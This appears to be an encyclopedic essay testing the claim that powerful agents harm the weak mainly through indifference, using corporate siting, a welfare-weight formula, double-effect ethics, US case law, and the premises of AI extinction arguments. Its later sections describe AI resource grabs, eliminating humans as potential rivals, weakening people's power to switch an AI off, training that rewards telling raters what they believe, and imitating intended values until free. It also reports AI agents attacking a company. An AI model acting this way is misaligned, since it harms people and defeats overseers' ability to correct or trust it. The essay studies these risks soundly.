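# Indifference rather than hostility as the main way powerful agents harm the powerless

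## The claim and how it can be tested

The best-known short statement of how artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy people without wishing them harm comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he wrote that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but could use the atoms in your body for something else. Writers on AI often pair this sentence with the example of engineers who flood a valley for a dam and drown the ants living there. The engineers want electricity and have no grudge against the ants.

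Both images express the view that powerful agents harm weak ones mostly through indifference and much less often through hostility. An indifferent agent gives the welfare of the weak no weight, for or against, while a hostile one counts harm to them as a gain. This is a factual claim that applies well beyond AI, so we can test it on powerful agents that already exist, such as companies and the governments that license them.

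### Where the slogan and the ants come from

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006) is a draft of the chapter, dated 31 August and written two years before the book came out. Its early pages criticize the habit of reading human feelings into machines. Yudkowsky argued that all humans share the same basic emotions because natural selection gave them the same machinery, and so they expect any clever being to share them too. One of his examples was Agent Smith, the computer program in the film *The Matrix*, who starts out cool and unemotional but later shows human disgust on his face. An AI that engineers build by means other than natural selection need not feel disgust or hatred, but the threat is that it need not feel affection either.

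The sentence about atoms comes at the end of a scenario in which an AI has obtained molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky supposed that the AI could use these machines to rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would kill everyone unless it took account of the effect on living things. Readers who see the sentence on its own miss that it assumes this kind of power, without which an AI could not use anyone's atoms, whatever it felt about them.

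Later versions of the claim assume less. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued from what humans need to stay alive rather than from the atoms they are made of. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", they wrote that human survival takes scarce resources and that AIs may have other uses for them. For example, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes. In an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky argued that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else the AI could have done with the same materials.

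The dam example came later than the slogan, in October 2015, when a teacher of AI asked the physicist Stephen Hawking on Reddit how to talk to students who had heard about "evil AI". Hawking answered that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", in a reply reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). In his example, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants but will still flood an anthill.

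The comparison with ants is much older. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), an artilleryman who has survived the Martian invasion tells the narrator that it never was a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants" (chapter "The Man on Putney Hill", Standard Ebooks edition). Ants build their cities, he says, until men want them out of the way. The comparison is then corrected, because humans are "eatable ants".

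None of these examples involves hatred, but the harm comes about in two ways. Hawking's ants die as a by-product, since the reservoir would fill just as well if the nest were empty. In Wells, the harm is a means to what the stronger party wants, because the Martians need human bodies for food and the human builders need the ants gone. The harm is also a means in Yudkowsky's atoms example, if one takes it literally, but a by-product in the 2010 energy argument.

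The versions also differ in what the builders know. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) describes engineers who "don't care or even notice". In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the physicist Max Tegmark has the person in charge discover the anthill just before turning the water on, and turn it on anyway. Engineers who hadn't noticed the ants might stop if somebody told them, but Tegmark's builder already knows and has shown how little he values the ants. Tegmark also states what Hawking left implicit, that the builder is more powerful than the ants. Without that difference in power, the conflict between their goals would not drown the ants.

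The ants are an imperfect stand-in for humanity. The research group AI Impacts has pointed out that humans could in principle trade with ants, which could carry out surveillance or make repairs in places too small for human hands. A colony of a million would eat only about two kilograms of food a day, and humans can force ants to do almost none of this work. People also make AI, whereas the ants had no part in making the people who flood them. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer therefore imagined ants that had been able to shape humans to serve their interests. He wrote a series of fictional memoirs by such humans and concluded that no version of the arrangement seems completely satisfactory, even for the ants.

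### Two claims that sound alike

People use the slogan and the ants to support two claims that need separate tests. The general claim is that most of the harm the powerful do to the powerless is a by-product of pursuing something else. The powerless are those who cannot leave, influence the decision or hold the agent accountable for it. Hawking's ants meet all three conditions because they cannot escape the flood, influence where the dam goes or hold the power company accountable. People seldom lack all three powers completely. A tenant who lives beside a smelter, for example, may be able to vote but unable to afford to move.

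The claim is about proportions, so it allows for some cruelty. A single massacre does not refute it, but it would be false if massacre and forced labour made up most of what the weak have suffered throughout history.

The AI claim is that a capable agent that does not care about humans endangers them just by using resources. People who make this claim usually mean a superintelligence that is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. A misaligned AI need not be malicious, and some misaligned goals might do no harm. The claim is conditional, since it leaves open whether anyone will build such an agent and how likely the agent's goals are to leave people out. If engineers learned to make machines that reliably cared about humans, the claim would still be true but would matter much less.

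Either claim could be true without the other. If historians showed that hatred, fear and revenge caused most of the harm that the strong have done, the general claim would be false. The AI claim could still be true, because an AI with none of those passions might have a use for the land. If nearly all such harm turned out to be a by-product, but usually stayed small because the powerful could spare people with so little effort, that would support the general claim and give some reason to doubt the AI claim.

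### Why industrial firms make a usable test

The comparison between companies and machines is old. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, counted corporations and armies among the "machines of flesh and blood" to which people hand over their decisions. The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, went further, arguing that corporations already are the powerful artificial agents people worry about. He said they are very good at gathering resources and have developed goals that do not quite match those of their founders, shareholders, employees or customers. He thought it more sensible to work out how to control corporations than to design rules for hypothetical machines.

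Industrial firms are particularly well suited to testing the claim. A chemical company pursues profit, a goal that has nothing to do with its neighbours as people, using land, air and water that they also need. Those neighbours range from homeowners with lawyers to villagers who hold no title to their fields. Researchers can therefore study siting, the choice of where to build a plant, dump or other facility, and see who ends up living next to it. They can also study what changes when neighbours gain voice or the protection of liability. Voice is any means of influencing the decision, such as votes, protest, complaints, unions or published information, and liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Permits, land prices, emission figures and sometimes internal files provide evidence about firms' motives.

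Conquest is another possible test case. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* takes its analogies for AI from it, including the settlers who seized land from Aboriginal people and treated their values and institutions as negligible. The gap in power there is closer to the one that people worry about with superintelligence. But conquest mixes indifference with hostility, and a test has to separate them. Hernán Cortés, who also appears in the essay, used calculated terror and torture against the Aztec Empire, which is very different from harming people because you fail to notice them.

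Recent work links AI and firms more closely. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm that hands work to an AI agent that values both the firm's expected profit and a score from a task nobody authorised. When such an agent damages other companies, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the damage is an externality, meaning harm to someone outside the decision, as with factory smoke. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the stronger argument that developers who build AI inside an economy that aims at endless growth would in effect be training it to pursue growth. If that is right, firms are partly a cause of the danger as well as a model for it.

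The comparison with firms is limited because firms consist of people and are subject to law. An employee can refuse an order or talk to a newspaper, and a court can order a company to stop. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) deals with an AI so strong that no third party could enforce a contract against it, and no company has ever been in that position. But managers can bring spite and prejudice to their decisions as easily as conscience. The role of human judgment in firms may also be shrinking. Hillis observed that a clerk could once ignore a company policy because it was unkind, and that this gets harder as firms build their policies into software.

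The psychologist Alison Gopnik raised a different doubt when Hillis presented his argument. She said that large corporations and nation states grew up with industrialisation, and that over the same period people on average became healthier and had fewer accidents. Hillis replied that the outcome depends on the balance of power between individuals and these organisations, and that technology may be shifting it. The general claim concerns only the harm that powerful agents do, so Gopnik's point does not count against it. Her point is more relevant to the AI claim, because it suggests that agents with goals of their own can leave most people better off, at least while those agents still need people as workers and customers.

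### What would count for and against

The clearest evidence of an agent's motives is what it gives up. For example, a company might have to choose between two towns for an incinerator, where the sites are equally good but the eastern one costs a million dollars less. An indifferent company would build in the east, whoever lives there, while a hostile one would pay the extra million if the people it disliked lived in the west. Similarly, spending money on filters that no law or customer demands would be evidence that the company cares about the residents.

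Indifference and prejudice are rarely so easy to separate in real cases. The eastern site may be cheap because its residents are poor, and they may be poor because earlier generations shut them out of better jobs and districts. A company without any prejudice would then choose much the same sites as a prejudiced one. Evidence therefore supports the general claim if harm follows costs and weak resistance across otherwise similar cases, and counts against it if harm still follows race or religion after researchers account for both factors.

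A fall in pollution after courts start to award damages is weaker evidence about motive than it looks, because a hostile company would also pollute less once the damages cost more than hurting people was worth to it. Indifference cannot explain harm that continues when the agent gains nothing from it, or harm that the agent pays to inflict.

Testing whether most harm comes from indifference requires deciding whether to count deaths, years of life lost or the number of people hurt, and the answer may change with the choice. Harm used as a means to an end also complicates the count. A plantation owner who forces people to work may feel no hatred for them, but their suffering is not a side effect of his plan, because the plan consists of making them work. Enough cases like his would disprove the general claim even if hatred were rare. The test also has to include wars, persecutions and forced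 labour, because companies exist to make money, and a study confined to them would find many harmful by-products and few massacres, and so be biased towards the claim.

Evidence for the AI claim has to be indirect, since no existing AI fits the definition of a superintelligence. The main argument for expecting trouble, which Hawking credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, is that an AI would probably seek survival and extra resources because both help with almost any goal. The claim would gain further support if AI systems took unauthorised computing power or access simply because it was useful, or if companies tended to endanger lives wherever neither law nor conscience held them back.

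Several findings would count against the claim. An AI might have goals it can complete, so that beyond some point more resources would be of no use to it. A biologist made a related objection to Hawking, that living species compete for resources because selection has bred them to reproduce, and an AI has no such history. Hawking accepted that a machine could have any goals, but answered that resources would help it achieve them. Sparing people might also take so few resources that even a very slight concern for them would protect them. Finally, people might be worth more to the AI alive. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, earlier economic work on catastrophic risk assumed that a misaligned superintelligence would do harm, and did not ask what incentives it would have to harm or to help. If living, productive humans brought such an AI more than their land and energy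 would, it would have reason to leave them alone even if it gave their welfare no weight.

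## Indifference, hostility and the motives between them

A short formula makes exact the idea that an agent's motive shows in what it gives up. For each option, the agent takes the profit, subtracts the penalty it expects, and subtracts the harm to other people multiplied by a number w. It then picks the option with the highest total:

value = profit − expected penalty − w × harm

The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 50 that a court would impose one time in ten counts as 5. The welfare weight, w, is how much the agent would give up to spare others one unit of harm. An indifferent agent has a weight of zero, so harm to others adds nothing to its calculation. An agent that cares has a weight above zero, and a weight of 1 means that it treats a dollar of someone else's loss like a dollar of its own. A hostile agent has a weight below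 zero, so subtracting the weighted harm raises its total, and the harm counts as a gain. Few managers do this calculation, but the formula can still describe their choices.

### Four sites

Imagine a company with four possible sites for a plant. The figures are invented, and both money and harm are in millions of dollars.

| Site | Profit | Harm | Expected penalty | Value at w = 0 | Value at w = −0.1 | Value at w = −0.5 | Value at w = 0.1 |
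|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 85 | 105 | 75 |
| B | 95 | 50 | 5 | 90 | 95 | 115 | 85 |
| C | 92 | 10 | 5 | 87 | 88 | 92 | 86 |
| D | 80 | 120 | 5 | 75 | 87 | 135 | 63 |

An indifferent company choosing between two sites, A and B, builds at B. Site A would earn more and do the same harm, but the people there are more likely to make the company pay for that harm, perhaps because they have lawyers. The harm therefore falls on the people with less power to resist, although the company has nothing against them.

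A mildly hostile company, with a weight of −0.1, also builds at B, but a strongly hostile one, with a weight of −0.5, builds at D, giving up 15 in profit to do 70 more units of harm. The company switches from B to D at a weight of about −0.21, which is 15 divided by 70. Moving from B to C costs the company 3 and spares the neighbours 40 units of harm, so any weight above 0.075 is enough to move it from B.

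Site B is thus the best choice for a company that slightly enjoys the harm, one that never thinks about it and one that feels a little sorry, so the choice of site rarely reveals the motive. Choosing a site like D, where doing more harm costs the agent money, does reveal it, because only a hostile agent would pay for that. Choosing C similarly suggests care, but only if the observer knows the penalties. A company that privately expected to pay more than 8 at B would choose C out of self-interest.

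Penalties can change where the company builds without changing what it wants. Suppose a new law raises the expected penalty at B from 5 to 20. For the indifferent company, B is now worth only 75, so it moves to C and the harm falls from 50 to 10. If C is unavailable, the company moves to A and does the same amount of harm to different people. The law can even increase the harm, because a company with a weight of −0.15 would have built at B before the change but now prefers D, where the harm is 120.

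A charge on every unit of harm, wherever it falls, would avoid both problems. It has the same effect as raising the welfare weight, so an indifferent company that pays 0.1 per unit behaves as if it gave others' welfare a weight of 0.1. Real penalties are rarely this uniform, and delays and companies' limited assets weaken them further.

### Prejudice as an unequal weight

So far the company has used one weight for everybody, but a prejudiced company uses a lower weight for one group than for another. *Environmental Justice*, a review by Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins of economic research on who lives near pollution, describes two forms this could take. A firm might prefer to protect white people from pollution, or it might want to harm other groups. The first firm gives white people a positive weight and others zero, so it is prejudiced without being hostile to anyone. The second gives the others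 a negative weight.

This milder kind of prejudice is hard to detect. Suppose the company gives a favoured group a weight of 0.1 and everyone else zero, and that favoured people live around site C. If favoured people also live around B, then B is worth 85 and C is worth 86, so the company builds at C. If other people live around B, it is worth 90, and the company builds there and does five times as much harm. Anyone who saw only the second decision would think the company was indifferent. Detecting the prejudice requires comparing the two decisions, so studies of siting need many places that are alike except for their residents.

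In *The Role of Demographic and Cost-Related Factors in Determining Where Plants Locate*, the economist Ann Wolverton (2009) tested, among other explanations, Hamilton's earlier proposal that owners or managers give up profit to put a polluting plant among people they want to discriminate against. Her model therefore treats the cost of discrimination as forgone profit. That fits the company that builds at D. It fits the selectively kind company less well, because that company loses money only by sparing the favoured group, and it makes as much as it can from harming the others, so a search for firms that lose money by polluting minority districts would miss it.

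### By-products and means

The welfare weight does not show whether the agent's plan depends on the harm. If site D earned 110 instead of 80 because the plant there ran on forced labour, an indifferent company would choose it. The company would be no more hostile than before, because the harm would now be a source of profit. Harm is therefore evidence of hostility only when the agent gives something up to cause it.

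One can tell a by-product from a means by imagining that the victims had all moved away before the agent began. If the plan would go just as well, the harm is a by-product, as with the dam and the ants. A slaveholder and a settler who wants the land but not its people both use harm as a means, but they want opposite things from their victims. If the victims had already left, the settler would be better off because he would not have to drive them out, while the slaveholder's plan would collapse because he would have nobody to put to work.

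The philosopher Warren Quinn drew this last distinction. He called harmful agency elimination when it "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents" and exploitation when it "benefits from the presence of the victim" (quoted in *Nonresponsible Killers*, 2018). He thought it would be unsurprising if people found exploitation harder to justify. According to the abstract of his *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), one reason using people is especially offensive is that the agent presumes the victim is available for his purposes. Reibetanz (1998) calls this presumption the "user attitude" and observes that people can benefit others as a means to their own ends without having it. An employer who pays a decent wage uses the workers for profit, but normally also helps them get what they want.

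A settler who takes land need not hate the people living on it. If he gives their welfare no weight, he will clear the land in whatever way is easiest for him, which might be purchase in one valley and massacre in the next. Chasing them far beyond any land he wanted, at a loss to himself, would suggest hostility. A slaveholder may also give no weight to the welfare of the people he enslaves, but he has a financial reason to keep them fit. If he cripples a healthy worker for no gain, he is accepting a loss in order to do harm, and that is hostility. Threats and beatings that make people work harder can come from indifference, because he is using them as a means to get more work done.

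The example of the slaveholder also weakens the objection that people might be worth more to an AI alive than dead. An indifferent agent that finds people useful has a reason to keep them alive but no reason to leave them free.

The distinction between harms caused as by-products and harms caused as means has long mattered to moral philosophers because of the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The doctrine is usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. A standard example compares two bomber pilots who kill the same number of civilians, one as a foreseen effect of bombing a military target and the other in order to break the enemy's will.

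The distinction is harder to draw when the harm is very close to what the agent wants. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the second pilot needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes a similar puzzle from Philippa Foot. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers as flood water rises. They blast him out with dynamite and explain that they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". An AI that took the atoms in human bodies could offer the same excuse, since it would have no use for the deaths themselves, only for the atoms.

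Quinn's solution was to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves his purpose and harms them, even if the harm itself is of no use to him. Fischer and his co-authors replied that this covers too many cases. In their example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he gets Sam to go to a coffeehouse by inventing a story about music there, and a drunken driver kills Sam on the way. Jack involved Sam for his own purposes and Sam died as a result, but nobody would put Jack in the same category as the pilot.

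*Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) added a condition to the definition about what the agent believes. The agent must intend some effect on the victim and believe that this effect is harmful in itself or will bring a significant harm or a high probability of one. Jack did not believe this, but the pilot, the explorers and the AI all would. The revised definition also fits the cases that matter most here, since the dam builder intends nothing for the ants, while the settler intends to remove people and knows what removal will do to them.

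Harm to factory workers is harder to classify as a means or a by-product. A mill owner who knows that the dust in his mill ruins lungs needs people at the machines but doesn't need them ill. Under McMahan's definition the illness is a means, because the owner intends the workers to stand where he believes the dust will harm them. If we ask only what the owner needs for his plan to work, the illness is a by-product, since healthy workers would serve him just as well. Treating it as a by-product suits the general claim about indifference better, because a large class of industrial harm then counts as by-products too. Anyone counting harms should therefore say how they have classified workplace disease.

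People are also more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, according to research by Joshua Knobe described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. If someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower, many people will say that he meant to kill the worker. They are less likely to say so if he diverted it to save five lives, although the worker's death is a side effect in both cases. Accounts of companies that "deliberately" poisoned a town may contain the same error. What the company was willing to pay is better evidence of its motive than the word "deliberately".

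Calling a harm a by-product does not excuse it. Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect of a good end must accept extra risk or give up some benefit to keep the harm small. In the four-site example, that means accepting 3 less in profit to build at C. An agent that meets this condition has a positive welfare weight, so an indifferent agent cannot use the doctrine to justify the harm it causes.

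### "Because of" and "in spite of"

American courts have had to make similar distinctions. In *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans an absolute lifetime preference for state jobs. Few women had been able to serve in the military, so the law severely disadvantaged them. The evidence included 50 sample lists of candidates, and on every one, veterans with lower scores had displaced at least one woman.

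The Court accepted that the legislators must have known that most veterans were men. It nevertheless upheld the law, because knowing the consequences is not enough to show a discriminatory purpose; the legislature must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to the group, not merely "in spite of" it. A judge in the lower court had asked how anyone could call such an inevitable result unintended. The Supreme Court answered that inevitability can support a strong inference that lawmakers wanted the harm, but that an inference is "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and the history of this law suggested that they had not wanted it. Justice Stevens added that the preference also disadvantaged almost 1.9 million men, compared with just under 3 million women, which was hard to reconcile with a plan to favour men.

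The Court's distinction between acting because of a harm and acting in spite of it only partly matches the distinction between hostility and indifference. A lawmaker who wants to hurt a group acts because of the harm, but so does a settler who votes to expel people from land he wants, even if he bears them no ill will. Lawmakers who act in spite of the harm include both those who regret it and those who are indifferent to it.

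The Court's phrases poorly describe legislators who give one group's losses less weight than another's. Legislators might, for example, let the preference stand because the losers were women, when they would have dropped it if it had shut out men on the same scale. Such legislators do not want women to lose, so on a literal reading of the phrases they act "in spite of" the harm. But they accept the harm only because they give women's losses less weight, which is prejudice in the sense defined above. To detect this prejudice, a court would have to ask what they would have done if the burden had fallen on men.

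### Whether knowing disregard is still indifference

The dam builder might never notice the ants, or he might find them and turn on the water anyway. A prison case brought the question of what an official must know to the Supreme Court. Dee Farmer, a transgender woman serving a sentence for credit card fraud, said that another inmate beat and raped her within two weeks of officials placing her in the general population of a federal penitentiary for men. She sued the officials for "deliberate indifference" to her safety, a phrase the Court had used in earlier cases but never defined.

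The U.S. Supreme Court's *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994) placed deliberate indifference between carelessness and an intention to harm. A prison official is liable if he "knows of and disregards an excessive risk to inmate health or safety", even if he doesn't believe that an attack will happen. He is not liable if he was truly unaware of the risk, even an obvious one, or if he responded reasonably and the harm happened anyway. The Court sent the case back for reconsideration because the trial court might have given too much weight to the prisoner Farmer's failure to warn the officials.

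This rule seems to favour an official who licenses a smelter and never asks who lives downwind. The Court addressed this problem in two ways. If a risk was obvious, a judge or jury may conclude that the official knew of it, and an official who strongly suspects the truth cannot escape liability by refusing to check. One of the Court's examples was a prison official who knows that staff are using a single needle for everyone's flu shots, but won't listen to a subordinate who he suspects will explain the danger.

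The formula helps to show why a lack of curiosity about victims is a sign of indifference in particular, provided that finding out about the harm would have been cheap. Suppose that the harm at site B is equally likely to be 0 or 100, and that a survey would settle which. A company with a weight of 0.1 would pay up to 2 for the survey, because it would build at B if the harm were 0 and at C if it were 100. A strongly hostile company would also pay, to find out where it could do the most damage. An indifferent company would pay nothing, since it would build at B whatever the result.

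A law that punishes only those who knew of a risk may also discourage officials from asking, even those who care a little. The Court doubted that its rule would give prison officials a serious motive to avoid finding out, but a company facing a large liability might respond differently.

The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows how officials can go from not asking about a harm to knowing about it. The city changed its water source in April 2014 to save money, and as Banzhaf and his co-authors recount, the state's environmental agency did not test what the new water would do to the old pipes. Residents complained about the smell and colour after a month. When researchers later found high levels of lead in the water and in children's blood, state officials told the public to disregard the studies. The city returned to its old source 17 months after the switch. The failure to test could have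 been carelessness, but dismissing the studies is closer to the case of the official who won't listen to his subordinate, unless the officials honestly believed that the researchers were wrong.

Knowing disregard is still indifference under the definition used here, because the welfare weight measures how much an agent cares, not how much it knows. A company may build at B to earn 3 more, knowing exactly what this will do to the people around it, without wanting them hurt. Its choice shows only that its weight is below 0.075. It may still care about them a little, as most agents that we call indifferent probably do, but not enough to change what it does.

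Knowledge matters more to the remedy. If a company with a weight of 0.1 wrongly believes that the harm at B is only 5, it will build there, but it will move to C once somebody shows it that the true figure is 50. Telling an indifferent company the true figure changes nothing unless the information also reaches someone who can make the company pay. Many people would also judge the builder who knows about the ants more harshly than the one who never noticed them, and the Court's rule is likewise harsher on the builder who knows.

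In *Farmer*, the Court also noted how difficult it would be to determine the state of mind of a government body rather than an official. The same difficulty arises with companies. The formula avoids it because a welfare weight describes a pattern of choices, which need not come from a single mind. Even if every manager in a company is kind, the company's weight will be zero if none of them has the authority to spend 3 million dollars to spare the neighbours.

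## The AI argument, premise by premise

The claim that an indifferent AI would endanger people just by using resources breaks down into five premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence may have goals in which human welfare has no weight.
2. More resources serve almost any goal.
3. Humans live on resources that such an agent could use.
4. The agent could take those resources.
5. Nobody could make it pay for taking them.

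Therefore, such an agent would destroy or displace humans without any ill will.

In the formula for a company choosing a site, premise 1 sets the welfare weight to zero and premise 5 sets the expected penalty to zero, which leaves only the profit. Premises 2 to 4 give reasons to think that taking the resources people live on would be profitable. But the agent would take them only if doing so brought it more than any alternative, including leaving people alone. The premises don't establish this, and much of the dispute is about whether it is true.

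### Where the premises come from

Premise 2 goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. His main example was a chess-playing robot. In a later version on his website, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot seeks more computing power to run its algorithms and more money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro compared such a robot to "a human sociopath fixated on chess" (Self-Aware Systems), a description that fits an agent with a welfare weight of zero.

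The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated premises 1 and 2 in general form in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI kind. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading for these, since people can have a reason to do something, such as filling in a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

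Bostrom applied both theses to an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's remark that humans "might constitute potential threats" to such an AI and certainly constitute physical resources. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms makes the second point, which is premise 3.

As Gallow notes, Bostrom hedged most of his claims and flagged them as speculative, whereas Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that literally everyone on Earth would die. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made that forecast the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The five premises could justify Bostrom's worry without justifying this forecast, which also requires premise 1 to be likely, not just possible.

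### Three routes to human extinction

Soares has described three ways in which an AI that gave people no weight might kill them. The first is to burn the biosphere, including people, for energy that the AI could use to think faster or launch its spacecraft sooner. Soares's rough figure, given from memory, is that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Soares argues that even this seemingly small head start would matter, because the universe is expanding and a short delay puts some galaxies out of reach for ever.

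The second route is to take the sunlight. If an AI enclosed the sun in a shell of solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Soares argued that an indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere too, as long as that yielded more energy than it took to collect. The sun holds far more energy than the biosphere, but the AI could take both, so having the sun would not give it a reason to leave living things alone.

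On the third route, the AI kills humans because they might build a rival. People who have made one superintelligence could make another with different goals that might be able to threaten the first. Killing everyone could be easier than guarding against any later systems they build.

We can identify which of these harms are by-products by again imagining that the victims had all moved away beforehand. An AI that wanted sunlight would do just as well with nobody on Earth, and one that wanted to burn the forests would do almost as well. One that feared a rival would be better off, like the settler who no longer had to drive anyone out. The third route is therefore harm as a means, of the kind Quinn called elimination, so the AI argument does not rest on by-products alone. The ant analogy fits this route poorly, because an engineer who floods a valley is not trying to stop the ants from competing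 with him.

On the first two routes, people die because they are too weak to resist, but on the third they die because they might still be able to. A population that could no longer build a second superintelligence would give the AI no such reason to kill it. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* treats harm that an AI aims to cause as much more dangerous than incidental damage, although neither requires malice. One reason to agree is that factory smoke does not adapt to filters, but an agent trying to overcome resistance will adapt when people change their defences.

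Clark (2026) developed a more general version of the third route in *The Veto Variable*. As long as people can switch an AI off or change its goal, they might prevent it from achieving its current one. An AI that regards its goal as settled therefore has a reason to weaken their power to intervene. It could do that by killing them, but also by making itself indispensable or by influencing the few people who control the switch so that they never use it. The last two methods need not hurt anyone, so even an AI that correctly valued human welfare might use them. People would then be alive and well supplied but would no longer have real control.

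Clark accepts that an agent unsure of its own goal might prefer to keep human oversight, because people could correct its mistakes. Southan, Ward and Semler raise another objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. If they are right, an AI would have less reason to resist retraining. It might still resist being switched off, because then it couldn't pursue any goal.

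### Whether its goals would leave people out

The orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligence could be indifferent to people. To expect that it would be, we need an account of how its goals form. Cold Takes offers one based on trial-and-error training, in which people rate an AI's answers and the ratings shape its later behaviour. When the raters are mistaken, as they sometimes are, they would mark down a system that had learned to answer honestly but not one that had learned to say whatever they would believe. Training therefore favours the second system, although nobody wanted it. The post assumes that developers take no specific measures against this.

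Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, agrees that some misalignment is likely but denies that it would be as severe as the argument requires. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires an AI that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or that values something else so much that this weight makes no difference. Thorstad finds nothing close to that in the known failures. In one, an agent rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests.

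Thorstad also tested an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with this one aim and say whether it would consider such a plan. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The refusal is good evidence against the old fear that a powerful AI would take instructions too literally and miss what people meant. It is weaker evidence about how much weight the model gives to people's welfare. A system that had only learned what raters approve of would give the same answer, and Thorstad notes that an AI intent on disempowering humanity would be unlikely to announce its plan. How AI agents behave with access to real computers is a better test than what a chatbot says it would do.

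A more hopeful argument is that AI systems would learn values close to human ones. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component could ruin the result. An AI with every human value except boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that people make this sort of mistake when they write down human values from memory, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. Systems that learn from many examples of faces include the nose, and if they learn values equally well, their errors may be no larger than the differences between one person's values and another's.

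Grace made an exception for a system that understands its situation and imitates the intended values until it is free to act on its own. Such a system could have almost any goals. We can infer little from the size of the errors in ordinary learning about how often training would produce one.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) objects that language models have no goals of their own. He argues that living things have values because they must keep maintaining themselves or die, whereas a language model produces text for people and takes its goals from their requests. He thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they have also absorbed human values from human writing. He adds that real values are too numerous to combine into a single score. Someone buying a product may care about its price, safety, looks and effect on the environment, and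 has no exact way to weigh one against another. Heylighen concludes that no machine could maximise a complete measure of value for the real world, because none could compute one.

This weakens the argument less than it seems to. Omohundro's robot needs a goal, but the goal can come from anywhere, including a user who asks for as much profit as possible. Having many values protects people only if their welfare is one of them. A company may care about profit, market share and reputation, with no formula for combining them, and still give its neighbours no weight.

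### Whether most goals favour gaining resources

Premise 2 is ambiguous, because something can serve a goal without being worth pursuing. Thorstad distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that resources or power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue them. The argument depends on the strongest, that these agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

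Thorstad admits that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An agent that fits premise 1 lacks at least his concern for other people's welfare. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he does not try to become one because the wealth is not worth the time it would take and he might fail. His example is harder to dismiss because those reasons could also hold back an indifferent agent.

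To test the thesis formally, Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. He gave each way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her. He drew these numbers at random, independently and symmetrically around the same average, and assumed that Sia picks the option with the highest expected score. He proved that, given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. But in more complicated choices, he found that she tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are and give her more choices later. He found no such bias towards survival, better technology or more resources.

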